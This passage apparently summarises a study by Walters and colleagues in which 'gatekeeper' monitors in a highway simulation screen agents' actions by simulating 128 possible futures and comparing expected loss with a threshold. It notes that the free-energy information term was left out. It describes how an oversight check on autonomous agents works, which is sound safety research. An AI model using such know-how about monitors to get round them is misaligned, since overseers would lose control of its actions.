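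Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers in a highway simulation, where the roads became safer even when only a few cars had one. Each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and compared the expected loss with a threshold. Because the gatekeepers could observe everything relevant on the road, the researchers left out the information term, the part of free energy that makes agents curious. This reduced the score to an ordinary expected loss, so the information term did not contribute to the safety improvement.
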